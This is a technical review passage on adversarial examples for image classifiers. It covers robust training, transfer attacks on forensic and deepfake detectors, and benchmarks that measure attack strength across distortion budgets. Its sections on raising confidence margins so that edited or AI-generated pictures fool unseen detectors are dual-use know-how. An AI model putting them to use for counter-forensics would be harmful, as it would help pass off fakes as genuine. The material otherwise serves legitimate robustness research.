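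Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared the results on CIFAR-10. The standard and friendly networks in the first three rows share an architecture, and the TRADES networks have a slightly deeper one. All entries are accuracies, and the budgets in the first column apply to training.

| Training method | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini and Wagner, ℓ∞ version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
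| Friendly, 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| Friendly, 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| Friendly TRADES, 8/255 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 54.3% |
| Friendly TRADES, 16/255 | 84.4% | 57.1% | 54.4% |

At 8/255, stopping early raised accuracy on ordinary images by about two percentage points and left robust accuracy almost unchanged. With the larger training budget, the gain in ordinary accuracy disappeared, and robust accuracy was two to four points higher than with standard training but at most half a point higher than with TRADES. The standard and TRADES figures came from earlier publications, so differences in training may explain some of these gaps.

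In tests on two smaller networks, stopping at the first error (τ = 0) gave the highest accuracy on ordinary images but lower robust accuracy. Robust accuracy rose as τ increased to about 2 and then levelled off, while ordinary accuracy kept falling. Training therefore needs examples some way past the decision boundary, but full-strength PGD pushes them further than is useful.

Early stopping also allowed training to work with larger budgets. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under standard training fell sharply at budgets above about 0.06, or 15/255, while friendly training continued to work. This fits the straight-line example. If the attack stops at its first error, extra budget mostly affects images that the network still classifies correctly. Early stopping did not fully prevent the decline, partly because the step size grew with the budget. With τ = 3, robust accuracy began to fall above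 0.09, and both friendly and standard training did badly against Carlini and Wagner's attack above about 0.075.

In later tests with AutoAttack, friendly training performed roughly as well as TRADES. *RobustBench* lists a friendly-trained network with 84.5% accuracy on ordinary images and 53.5% under attack, and a TRADES network of the same architecture with 84.9% and 53.1%.

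## Stopping at a chosen confidence, and success on other models

In a transfer attack, an image that has only just crossed the source model's decision boundary often fails to fool the target model. The attacker can push the image further by allowing more distortion or by requiring a larger confidence margin on the source model. Distortion and confidence usually rise together, so it is hard to tell which of them improves transfer.

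### Why an example near one boundary fails on another

Two networks trained for the same task agree on most images, but their boundaries differ. In the previous section's straight-line example, the source network's boundary is at a distance of 0.25. Suppose the target network's boundary is at 0.35 in the same direction. A search for the smallest distortion returns an image at 0.253, and an attack that stops at its first error returns one at 0.3. The target still classifies both images correctly. An attack that uses its full budget of 0.8 returns an image that both networks misclassify.

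The boundaries may also face different ways. If the target's boundary is flat, and the attack moves at an angle θ to the shortest route across it, the image has to travel

> minimum distance on the target / cos θ

If the minimum distance to the boundary is 0.25, the image must move 0.5 to reach it at an angle of 60°, and 2.9 at 85°. At 90° it never reaches the boundary. More distortion can therefore make up for a moderate difference between two networks, but it can't make a perturbation work if it is unrelated to the target.

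### Forensic detectors in 2018

Image forensics uses networks to find traces of editing, and an attacker wants an edited picture to pass as untouched. In 2018, Barni and colleagues tested transfer on two forensic tasks. One was detecting median filtering, which replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood, here 5 by 5 pixels. The other was detecting images shrunk to 80% of their size.

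They used two networks: BSnet, with three convolutional layers, and a deeper one with nine, which later work calls BC+net. They trained each on photographs from RAISE, taken with three cameras, or from VISION, taken with phones and tablets. The source and target networks could differ in architecture, training data or both. For each combination, they attacked 500 greyscale patches of 128 by 128 pixels with I-FGSM and JSMA, each at two strengths.

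As described earlier, the average PSNR stayed above 40 dB and nearly every attack succeeded on the source. But in 26 of the 32 combinations, no more than 18.1% of the examples fooled the target. Five of the six exceptions came from I-FGSM at its larger step size:

| Task | Source | Target | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median filtering | BSnet, VISION | BSnet, RAISE | 94.2% |
| Median filtering | BSnet, RAISE | BSnet, VISION | 84.5% |
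| Median filtering | BSnet, RAISE | BC+net, RAISE | 82.5% |
| Median filtering | BSnet, VISION | BC+net, RAISE | 79.6% |
| Resizing | BSnet, RAISE | BSnet, VISION | 69.2% |
| Resizing | BSnet, VISION | BC+net, RAISE | 0.4% |
| Resizing | BSnet, VISION | BSnet, RAISE | 0.2% |
| Resizing | BSnet, RAISE | BC+net, RAISE | 0.2% |

Every row has an average PSNR of 40.0 dB and a 100% success rate on the source model, but the transfer rate ranges from 0.2% to 94.2%, so PSNR alone can't predict it. On the resizing task, swapping the two training sets changed the transfer rate from 69.2% to 0.2%, even though the architecture stayed the same.

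This version of I-FGSM stops as soon as the model misclassifies the image, so the step size determines how far past the boundary the image lands. The larger step was 2.55 grey levels, and the largest change to any pixel also averaged 2.55, so one step was nearly always enough, though a fraction of that distance may have sufficed. With steps a tenth as long, the transfer rate never exceeded 18.1%.

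The sixth exception was JSMA at its stronger setting, which transferred 78.2% of the time on resizing from the RAISE-trained BSnet to the VISION-trained one. JSMA otherwise transferred worse than I-FGSM. Barni and colleagues suggest that JSMA overfits the source network, because it changes only the few pixels that network is most sensitive to.

### A PSNR limit as a stopping rule

If overshooting the boundary helps, an attack can do it on purpose. Li, Tondi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased-confidence Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Counter-Forensics*, first tried continuing the attack until the PSNR fell to a chosen limit. Lowering the PSNR did not reliably make the attack stronger in their preliminary experiments, for which they give no figures.

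The first of their two reasons is the complicated shape of the decision boundary. A PSNR limit fixes how far the image moves but not where it ends up, and additional steps may move it along the boundary or back towards it. The thin band of errors described earlier is an extreme case, in which a longer step returns the image to its correct class.

The second reason is that gradients vanish once the image is past the boundary. For a detector with two classes and a confidence margin of m, the softmax probability of the wrong class is

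> p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ)

and its slope with respect to the margin is p(1 − p). The slope is 0.25 at the boundary, 0.0066 at a margin of 5 and 0.000006 at a margin of 12. An attack that follows the gradient of this probability soon has almost nothing to follow. Attacks that use only the sign of the gradient can continue for longer, until the computer rounds the entries to zero.

### Stopping when the margin is large enough

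Li and colleagues replaced the PSNR limit with a limit on the margin. The attack ends only when

> logit of the wrong class − logit of the true class > c

Setting c to 0 gives the usual rule of stopping at the first misclassification. If the attack never reaches the required margin, it reports a failure, even if it has found images that the source misclassifies. In the straight-line example, where the margin is 4(t − 0.25) and the steps are 0.1 long, c = 0 stops the attack at 0.3 and c = 1.5 stops it at 0.7. With c = 3, the attack would need a distance of more than 1.0, so it would fail on a budget of 0.8.

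Carlini and Wagner's attack already had a confidence setting, κ, but it works differently. It appears inside the penalty that the attack minimises, which for two classes is

> max(logit of the true class − logit of the wrong class, −κ)

The penalty falls until the margin reaches κ and is flat after that. This pushes the attack toward a margin of κ but doesn't guarantee it, because the objective also includes the distortion. In the straight-line example with κ = 1 and a weight of 0.2 on the penalty, the objective is lowest at a distance of 0.4, where the margin is only 0.6. The weight must be at least 0.25 for the margin to reach 1.

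Li and colleagues found that a standard implementation sometimes returned images with a margin below κ. They therefore set κ equal to c and added their own stopping condition, using κ to guide the search and c to decide whether to accept the result. They applied the same condition to PGD, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM, which adds momentum to I-FGSM by carrying over part of each earlier gradient.

### What a larger margin gained

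The 2020 experiments added a third task, detecting faint random noise, to the two earlier ones, and a third network, VGGnet, with 13 convolutional layers. All three networks were small detectors by current standards, choosing between two answers for greyscale patches of 128 by 128 pixels. The researchers attacked 500 edited images in each test, and the success rate on the source network was at or near 100%.

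The clearest results came from median filtering, with VGGnet as the source and BSnet as the target. Each entry gives the transfer rate and the average PSNR of the successful attacks.

| Required margin c | Carlini and Wagner | PGD | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.4% at 69.1 dB | 5.4% at 67.5 dB | 27.2% at 58.1 dB |
| 12 | 50.6% at 54.6 dB | 55.0% at 52.0 dB | 71.0% at 47.9 dB |
| 12.5 | 70.1% at 51.5 dB | 79.0% at 48.9 dB | 88.2% at 45.3 dB |
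| 13 | 91.2% at 48.1 dB | 94.6% at 45.4 dB | 96.4% at 42.5 dB |

With Carlini and Wagner's attack, transfer rose from 8.4% to 91.2%, and the final images still had a PSNR of 48.1 dB, equivalent to a typical change of one grey level. At c = 0, the typical change was 0.09 of a grey level, and saving the image with whole-number pixel values would mostly erase it.

The margin is a poor measure of distance. Raising it from 0 to 12 increased the typical change by about 0.4 grey levels, and raising it from 12 to 13 added another 0.5. The scale also depends on the source network. The researchers used values of c up to 20 for VGGnet and up to 400 for one version of BSnet, so an attacker must find a suitable value for each source.

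Noise detection followed the same pattern. Carlini and Wagner's examples transferred between versions of BSnet trained on different photographs 0.2% of the time at a PSNR of 65.0 dB, and 95.4% of the time at 45.5 dB. Momentum made little difference in most tests. Transfer was harder for resizing detection, where Carlini and Wagner's attack reached only 64.4% from VGGnet to BSnet, at a PSNR of 32.2 dB.

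### When a larger margin did not help

On the resizing task from BSnet to BC+net, a very large margin slightly reduced transfer:

| Required margin c | Carlini and Wagner | PGD | I-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% at 68.3 dB | 0.4% at 66.9 dB | 0.4% at 58.7 dB |
| 50 | 82.4% at 45.9 dB | 65.2% at 42.3 dB | 66.2% at 41.9 dB |
| 80 | 85.2% at 39.3 dB | 84.0% at 35.5 dB | 82.4% at 35.3 dB |
| 100 | 80.4% at 34.0 dB | 82.8% at 31.6 dB | 83.8% at 31.6 dB |

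Li and colleagues suggest that some images move so far that they cross the target's boundary twice, so the target classifies them correctly again while the source still gets them wrong. This is plausible but untested, since they illustrate it with a sketch rather than a measurement along the path. The drop in transfer is also small, at 24 of 500 images for Carlini and Wagner's attack and 6 for PGD, and I-FGSM improved slightly over the same range. It is safer to conclude that transfer had levelled off by c = 80, while the PSNR fell by another four or five decibels.

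In the opposite direction, from BC+net to BSnet, a larger margin raised transfer on resizing from 0–2% to only about 20% before the images became too distorted. Li and colleagues attribute this to nearly vanishing gradients in the source network. When both the architecture and the training photographs differed, the best result on resizing was 40.0%, at 31.2 dB.

### Comparison with input diversity

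Making the perturbation depend less on the details of the source model can also improve transfer. DI²-FGSM, a version of I-FGSM with input diversity, randomly resizes and pads the image before computing some of its gradients. Li and colleagues ran it for fixed numbers of steps, so its results can be compared with I-FGSM's under the confidence rule at similar PSNRs.

| Task, source and target | I-FGSM with a required margin | Input diversity |
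|---|---|---|
| Median filtering, VGGnet to BSnet | 71.0% at 47.9 dB | 51.8% at 48.3 dB |
| Resizing, BSnet to BC+net | 66.2% at 41.9 dB | 33.8% at 41.2 dB |
| Noise, BSnet (RAISE) to BSnet (VISION) | 88.2% at 41.0 dB | 10.2% at 40.0 dB |
| Resizing, BSnet (RAISE) to BSnet (VISION) | 67.2% at 41.7 dB | 80.0% at 41.2 dB |

The confidence rule did better than input diversity in the first three rows and worse in the last. Some of the gap in the first row arises because the single step of DI²-FGSM fooled the source model on only 86.4% of the images. On noise detection, random resizing may disturb the faint traces that the detector relies on. The two techniques are compatible, and Li and colleagues suggest combining them.

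### Separating confidence from distortion

Whenever Li and colleagues raised c, the PSNR fell. The results for any single attack therefore show that more confidence and more distortion together improve transfer, but not how much each contributes.

Comparing different attacks gives a partial answer. Three results in the median-filtering table have nearly the same distortion, with a PSNR of 48 or 49 dB, but their transfer rates rose with the confidence c. The rate was 71.0% for I-FGSM with c = 12, 79.0% for PGD with c = 12.5, and 91.2% for Carlini and Wagner's attack with c = 13.

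The evidence for a separate effect of distortion is mixed. With c fixed at 12 in the same table, the attacks that distorted the image more also transferred more. For the resizing task, with transfer from BSnet to BC+net and c = 50, the order was reversed, and Carlini and Wagner's attack had the least distortion and the highest transfer. The attacks also perturb the image in different directions, so neither comparison isolates the effect of distortion.

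The two forensic studies overlap in one case, I-FGSM examples for resizing transferred from BSnet to BC+net, with both networks trained on RAISE. The 2018 attack succeeded 0.2% of the time at 40.0 dB, while the 2020 attack, with c = 50, succeeded 66.2% of the time with slightly less distortion, at 41.9 dB. The 2018 attack typically took one long step and stopped, whereas the 2020 attack took many short steps and continued until the margin was large. Barni and colleagues didn't report margins, and the networks may have been retrained between the studies, but the size of the gap suggests that how an attack uses its distortion matters a great deal.

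Distortion has very little effect unless it is in a useful direction. In the experiment by Szegedy and colleagues described at the start, larger perturbations transferred much better, but random noise of the same size caused few errors. A cleaner test of the effect of confidence would use projection to hold the PSNR fixed, then compare images that reach different margins on the same source.

### The AADD-2025 challenge

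The AADD-2025 challenge, run by IPLAB, a laboratory at the University of Catania, tested transfer on larger networks and made distortion part of the score. Teams were asked to alter 1,403 AI-generated pictures so that four deepfake detectors would accept them as real. They received two of the detectors, a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121, while the organisers kept the other two hidden until the evaluation. Göller, Graner and colleagues (2025) report in *Team RoMa @ AADD-2025* that the hidden pair were a ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) and a DenseNet-121 that analyses an image's frequencies instead of its pixels.

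The score had no fixed distortion limit. It added up the SSIM of each altered picture once for every detector that the picture fooled:

> score = sum, over all detectors and pictures, of SSIM × (1 if the detector labels the picture "real", otherwise 0)

A perfect entry would score 5,612. An entry that fooled both public detectors every time, with no visible change and no transfer, would score 2,806. The winning score was 2,740, so a team could in principle have won without fooling either hidden detector.

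The second- and third-place teams used a similar strategy. In *MIG-COW*, Seo, Baek and colleagues (2025) describe their second-place attack, which combines the gradients of several source networks.

| Entry | Score | Average SSIM | Public detectors fooled | Hidden transformer fooled | Hidden frequency detector fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | 2,709 | 0.916 | 99.9% | 1.5% | 9.7% |
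| Göller and colleagues | 2,679 | 0.934 | 98.3% | 3.2% | 3.9% |

Göller and colleagues earned 2,589 of their 2,679 points from the public detectors. Both teams included a ViT-B/16, the same architecture as the hidden transformer, among their source models, but it hardly helped. Seo and colleagues' ViT-B/16 recognised only about 70% of the fake pictures in the first place. When they removed it after the contest, their average success on the two hidden detectors rose from 5.6% to 7.2% and their score rose to 2,747, higher than the winner's.

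Fooling the source models more often also improved transfer only slightly. At the same budget of 0.02, PGD fooled the public pair 58.3% of the time and the hidden pair 4.0% of the time. The attack by Seo and colleagues fooled the public pair nearly 100% of the time, but the hidden pair only 7.2% of the time.

### How the winner used its distortion

*A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization* (Pei, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes a winning attack that changes a picture's internal representation in an image generator instead of its pixels. The generator turns the altered representation back into a picture. The attack first limits the change to 0.05, then raises the limit in steps up to 0.3, so that a successful attack does less damage to the picture.

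*Adversarial Attacks on Deepfake Detectors* (Battiato, Casu and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 0.74 to 0.93 for the SSIM of the top three entries. The second and third teams averaged 0.916 and 0.934, so the 0.74 must belong to the winner. At that SSIM, a score of 2,740 requires each picture to fool about 2.6 of the four detectors on average. Even if the attack always fooled both public detectors, it must have fooled the hidden ones roughly 32% of the time on average.

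That is about nine times the transfer rate of the third-placed entry, but it raised the score by only 2%, because the lower SSIM also reduced the points from the public detectors. An entry with an SSIM of 0.74 needed a success rate of about 30% on the hidden detectors to match the third team, so the leaderboard is a poor guide to which attacks transfer best. The organisers credit the top two teams with superior transfer "even against Vision Transformers", which is hard to reconcile with the second team's 1.5%.

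A separate experiment by Pei and colleagues shows the effect of the budget more directly. They built examples on the ResNet-50 and tested them on the DenseNet-121.

| Attack | Transfer | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 4/255 | 5.2% | 0.863 |
| Conventional, 8/255 | 15.4% | 0.788 |
| Conventional, 16/255 | 43.4% | 0.603 |
| Pei and colleagues | 100% | 0.781 |

Each doubling of the conventional attack's distortion budget roughly tripled transfer and made the picture look worse. Changing the method helped far more than adding distortion, since the latent attack reached 100% transfer at about the same SSIM as the conventional attack at 8/255.

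In their own entry, Göller and colleagues kept the changes to low-resolution pictures very faint, with an SSIM of 0.997, and allowed stronger changes to high-resolution ones, with an SSIM of 0.869. Success on the hidden detectors averaged 1.8% for the low-resolution pictures and 5.3% for the high-resolution ones. The two groups also had different pictures and attack algorithms, so the distortion may not account for all of the difference.

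The scoring rule could favor an attack that greatly reduced image quality for a modest net gain in score. In *MS-GAGA*, Ho, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared their attack with Carlini and Wagner's on the two public detectors. Theirs fooled the detectors about 99% of the time with an SSIM of 0.69 and scored 1,921. Carlini and Wagner's fooled them 71% to 74% of the time with an SSIM of 0.91 and scored 1,855, though a viewer might well prefer its pictures.

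### Later evidence on deepfake detectors and large models

*ARMOR++* (Korgialas, Lee and colleagues, 2026) returns to the AADD pictures with an attack that uses language models to choose settings for five kinds of perturbation. The attack mixes the perturbations and outputs the candidate with the highest probability of being real, averaged across its three source networks. This resembles a search for high confidence, but without a stopping threshold.

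They tested it on 713 low-quality pictures and a hidden ViT-B/16. The SSIM figures cover only pictures that fooled the hidden network.

| Attack | Hidden transformer fooled | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 3.8% | 0.846 |
| MI-FGSM | 6.8% | 0.743 |
| TI-FGSM | 15.1% | 0.904 |
| PGD from AutoAttack | 19.6% | 0.559 |
| ARMOR++ | 44.3% | 0.691 |

TI-FGSM, which smooths the gradient before each step, fooled at least one source model on 91% of the pictures. The other attacks almost always succeeded on the sources. Korgialas and colleagues conclude that visible damage and transfer are decoupled. The table shows that a more distorted picture isn't necessarily more transferable, since TI-FGSM transferred better than MI-FGSM with a higher SSIM. But it compares different attacks, so it can't show what happens when one attack is allowed more distortion.

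The other attacks in the table also had a fixed distortion limit of 8/255, while ARMOR++ could raise its limit to 16/255 when its search stalled, which may explain some of its advantage. The reported image quality also suggests this. The average SSIM was about 0.98 for the pictures counted against the source networks and 0.691 for those that fooled the hidden transformer. Those averages can't describe a single set of pictures, because even if every picture that failed to transfer had been identical to its original, the overall average would be only 0.86.

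The attack combines its perturbations in a mixing step that favours high confidence on the sources. When the researchers replaced this step with a plain average, success on the hidden transformer fell from 44.3% to 10.4% under the same schedule of distortion limits. This test also used fixed default settings, so the mixing step may not explain the whole drop.

An earlier result seems to support decoupling more strongly. *Adversarial Magnification to Deceive Deepfake Detection through Super Resolution* (2024) describes an attack that passes fake pictures through a super-resolution network, which sharpens and enlarges images. The correlation between the amount of change in a picture and the detectors' performance was between -0.1 and 0.1. But the changes were small, with an average SSIM around 0.97 and a PSNR around 40 dB, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of larger changes.

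When Yuan and colleagues tested large vision-language models at a range of distortion limits, as described earlier, transfer rose steeply as the limit grew. These tests have the same limitation as the forensic experiments, because a larger limit probably also brought the altered photographs closer to their targets on the source models. The results therefore support using a larger limit for transfer, but they do not show whether distortion or confidence caused the rise.

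Confidence may also matter once pictures circulate online, because an image that barely crosses a detector's boundary has little margin to lose when a website compresses it. IPLAB's *ACM AADD Challenge 2026* adds JPEG compression, newer AI-based compression, and processing like that of social media sites.

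## Measuring attacks and defences over all budgets

Most evaluations attack a classifier at one distortion budget, ε, and report its robust accuracy there. That result doesn't show how accurate the classifier is at other budgets or whether the attack missed any errors. Since 2020, researchers have made attacks more reliable by trying several on each image. More recent benchmarks also compare whole robustness curves, which plot robust accuracy against ε.

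### When robustness curves cross

Göpfert (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed using robustness curves instead of measurements at a single ε. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, then showed how much the choice of ε can matter. They trained a small convolutional network for CIFAR-10 with several methods and used PGD to estimate its robust accuracy under ℓ∞ perturbations.

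| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training gave the best result at 1/255 and the worst at 8/255, and papers on CIFAR-10 commonly use budgets in this range. Risse and colleagues also proved that testing a few budgets can't rule out such reversals. For any two lists of budgets with none in common, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers where the first classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and the second is more robust at every budget on the second list. The proof uses invented data, so it doesn't show how often reversals happen in practice.

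Of 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three large conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 gave results for only one budget. Focusing on a single budget may encourage overfitting to it. On MNIST and a similar dataset of clothing images, some robustness curves bend near the budget used in training. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have pushed the decision boundary only just past that distance.

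### AutoAttack

A single figure is also misleading when the attack is weak, because a failed attack looks the same as a good defence. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, designed AutoAttack so that every defence would face the same test, with no settings for the evaluator to choose. It runs four attacks at one ε:

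- APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, with the cross-entropy loss.
- APGD with a loss based on logits, aimed in turn at the nine most likely wrong classes.
- FAB, aimed at the same nine classes.
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 random changes and uses the classifier's scores but not its gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break. An image counts as robust only if all four fail.

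APGD starts with steps of 2ε. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size and returns to the best image found so far if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the steps and later ones are closer together, so the attack explores widely before it searches locally.

The logit-based loss is called the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly classified image whose three highest logits are z₁, z₂ and z₃, it is:

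> DLR = −(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

The picture of the cat, with logits of 5, 3 and 0, has a DLR of −0.4. The DLR stays at −0.4 if a defence multiplies every logit by 100, so it avoids the vanishing gradients described earlier for defensive distillation. The targeted version has a slightly different denominator but the same advantage.

Croce and Hein's results show why one attack isn't enough. The table gives robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 for three networks: Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, a k-winners-take-all network (which keeps only the largest activations in each layer), and a 2020 defence by Pang and colleagues.

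| Attack | Mądry and colleagues | k-winners-take-all | Pang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | 44.8% | 40.0% | 89.5% |
| APGD, targeted DLR | 44.3% | 32.3% | 0% |
| FAB | 44.8% | 79.3% | 0% |
| Square Attack | 53.1% | 20.4% | 35.8% |
| All four | 44.0% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Originally reported | 47.0% | 52.4% | 31.4% |

The three gradient attacks give nearly the same results on the adversarially trained network. On the k-winners-take-all network, FAB finds no errors beyond the existing ones, while random search does better than any gradient attack. An evaluator who used only APGD with cross-entropy would have ranked the defence by Pang and colleagues far above the others, although it has no robustness at this budget.

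AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 networks without random components, and the difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them. For the remaining network, the original evaluation used PGD with 180 restarts and gave a robust accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack did. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but don't claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

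The public leaderboard of *RobustBench*, which soon held more than 120 evaluations, helped make AutoAttack the norm. Its maintainers run the attack themselves instead of relying on results from a defence's designers. They exclude defences that AutoAttack can't test reliably, such as those with zero gradients, random components or an optimisation that runs for every input. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes AutoAttack as the standard tool.

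### How AttackBench scores an attack

An evaluator using AutoAttack cannot tell how many errors other attacks would have found. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, also point out that papers introducing new attacks often compare them unfairly. The papers use different models and measures, rely on library code that nobody has checked against the original, and give some attacks more computation than others.

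The AttackBench benchmark places a wrapper around each classifier to count an attack's forward and backward passes through it. Every attack gets 2,000 passes per image. After that, the wrapper returns the correct class and a gradient of zero, so the attack's code keeps running but can't make progress. The wrapper also records the smallest successful perturbation, so an attack isn't penalised for returning its last image instead of its best.

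A fixed-budget attack doesn't search for a minimum distance, so AttackBench runs it ten times with different budgets ε. AttackBench doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until one budget has failed and another has succeeded, then bisects the interval between the two. The ten runs share the 2,000 passes.

The benchmark then takes the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. The robustness curve drawn from these distances is the lower envelope, which no single attack's curve goes below. If the envelope reaches zero at ε₀, an attack's score on that model is:

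> optimality = (R − A) / (R − A*)

Here A is the area under the attack's curve and A* is the area under the envelope, both from 0 to ε₀. R is the ordinary accuracy multiplied by ε₀, which is the area for an attack that never succeeds in that range. The score is 1 for an attack that matches the envelope and 0 for one that never succeeds in that range. The attack's overall score is the average of its scores over the models.

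In this invented example, two attacks try to fool a classifier on four images that it originally gets right. The entries for each image are the distances the attacks find, in grey levels.

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Area up to 8 | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 2 | 4 | 6 | 12 | 5 | 0.92 |
| Attack B | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.77 |
| Smallest distance | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 4.75 | 1 |

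The envelope reaches zero at 8, so R is 8. Each area is the average of the four distances, with anything above 8 counted as 8. Attack A scores (8 − 5)/(8 − 4.75), or 0.92. If the attacks were tested at a single budget, the better one would depend on the budget chosen, because B fools more images at 3, A at 6, and B again at 8.

### Differences between implementations

Cinà and colleagues applied this test to 102 implementations of about 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. Only a few attacks came close to the envelope. On CIFAR-10, the best scores were 98.4% in ℓ0 for σ-zero (a sparse attack), 93.2% in ℓ1 for PDPGD (which adjusts the perturbation and a penalty weight together), 92.9% in ℓ2 for DDN, and 97.6% in ℓ∞ for targeted APGD. Even the best attack in each norm missed some perturbations that others found.

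Nearly all the top-ranked attacks set step length independently of gradient size, and none uses a fixed step size. A good search over ε partly makes up for a weak attack. For example, FGSM scored at least 62.9% in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 with about 60 passes per image, while one library's version of DeepFool scored 46.8%.

Scores sometimes varied more between implementations of the same attack than between different attacks. The original code for ℓ1 APGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10, but the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox scored about 26%. By default, the toolbox starts each search from five random points instead of one, which uses up the allowed passes before the attack can try smaller budgets. That default might help an evaluator who has no limit on computation, so the low score reflects the code and the limit on passes together.

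On ImageNet, the original code did worse than the version in AdvLib, another library, scoring 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞ compared with 95.9% and 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used DLR, but the researchers did not test whether the loss alone explains the gap. They also found coding errors that made some attacks crash. A paper that names only the attack it used, and not the implementation, therefore leaves out information that can greatly change the result.

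### Attack sets built for a query limit

AttackBench ranks attacks individually, but attacks that fail on different images can do better together. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues used AttackBench's optimality score to choose combinations of minimum-distortion attacks. They tested 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, on 1,000 images each under the ℓ0, ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. They chose the combinations using 17 of the models and tested those combinations on the other 13.

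The selection starts with no attacks. Each step either adds an attack or lengthens one already chosen, using whichever change raises the average score most per extra query. Each forward or backward pass counts as one query. Scionis and colleagues saved the set when it reached 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each larger set extends the smaller one, so an evaluator can start with the smallest and continue if necessary.

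The pool included FMN, DDN, σ-zero and APGD-min, a new minimum-distortion version of APGD. APGD-min sets and adjusts its own budget much as FMN does. Its step size changes in proportion to the budget, and at APGD's checkpoints it can halve the step size and return to the closest adversarial example. One run of APGD-min can therefore replace AttackBench's ten runs of APGD.

AutoAttack doesn't produce a curve, so the researchers ran it at ten budgets per model and joined the results with straight lines. The table compares AutoAttack with the 12,000-query sets on the 13 held-out models. The AutoAttack averages are derived from the published scores for each model.

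| Norm | AutoAttack, average optimality | New sets, average optimality | Models where the new set was at least as good, whole curve | Models where the new set was at least as good, customary budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 97.8% | 98.9% | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 97.1% | 99.6% | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 99.2% | 99.6% | 10 | 5 |

The advantage is clearest in ℓ2, where even the 4,000-query set matched or beat AutoAttack's curve on 12 models. In ℓ∞, the scores differ so little that the straight lines between AutoAttack's ten points could account for part of the gap. At the usual ℓ∞ budgets, AutoAttack found slightly more errors, with robust accuracy 0.2 percentage points lower on average. In ℓ0, which AutoAttack doesn't cover, the new sets scored between 98.1% and 99.8%.

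AutoAttack also often used fewer queries at a single budget, because it stops attacking an image once it has found an error. It averaged between 192 and 7,006 queries per image, depending on the model and norm. But it needs another run for each further budget on the curve, whereas the new sets produce the whole curve at once.

### Ranking defences by the whole curve

Scionis and colleagues also ranked the defences by their robust accuracy under AutoAttack at each of the ten budgets. In ℓ2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places as ε changed. In ℓ∞, all ten ImageNet models moved by at least two places. Some of these changes may matter little, because many models have similar accuracies at very small or very large budgets, and a difference of a few images can then change several ranks. The researchers found only one pair of models whose order in ℓ∞ reversed above the customary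 budget.

To rank defences without choosing a budget, they proposed the Defense Optimality Index. For each image, they take the minimum distances measured on all the models and keep the largest. These distances describe an imaginary model that is as robust on every image as the best real one, and its robustness curve is the defence frontier. The index is:

> area under the model's curve / area under the defence frontier

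Suppose the attacks find distances of 2, 3, 6 and 8 on four images for one model, and 5 on every image for a second. The frontier's distances are then 5, 5, 6 and 8. The areas are 4.75 for the first model, 5 for the second and 6 for the frontier, so the models' indices are 0.79 and 0.83. The second model has the higher index. It classifies every image correctly at a budget of 4 but none at 6, where the first model still classifies one correctly.

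As the example shows, the area under a complete curve equals the average minimum distance, counting the distance as zero for any image the model already gets wrong. The index therefore ranks models by this average. It gives extra weight to images far from the boundary, including any whose distance is large enough to change what a person would see.

Using the index requires choosing a norm but not a budget. The CIFAR-10 networks below differ mainly in the attacks used to train them, though their architectures and data also vary.

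| Norm used in training | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 72.2 | 17.3 | 19.9 | 13.5 |
| ℓ1 | 63.4 | 81.9 | 73.9 | 43.3 |
| ℓ2 | 50.1 | 64.1 | 82.0 | 54.5 |
| ℓ∞ | 36.0 | 25.5 | 54.2 | 87.7 |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ (Maini and colleagues) | 64.6 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 45.6 |

The indices are percentages. Each of the first four networks has the highest index of all 20 CIFAR-10 models in the norm used to train it. The ℓ∞-trained network ranks in the bottom half in every other norm, so a leaderboard for ℓ∞ alone would be a poor guide to its general robustness.

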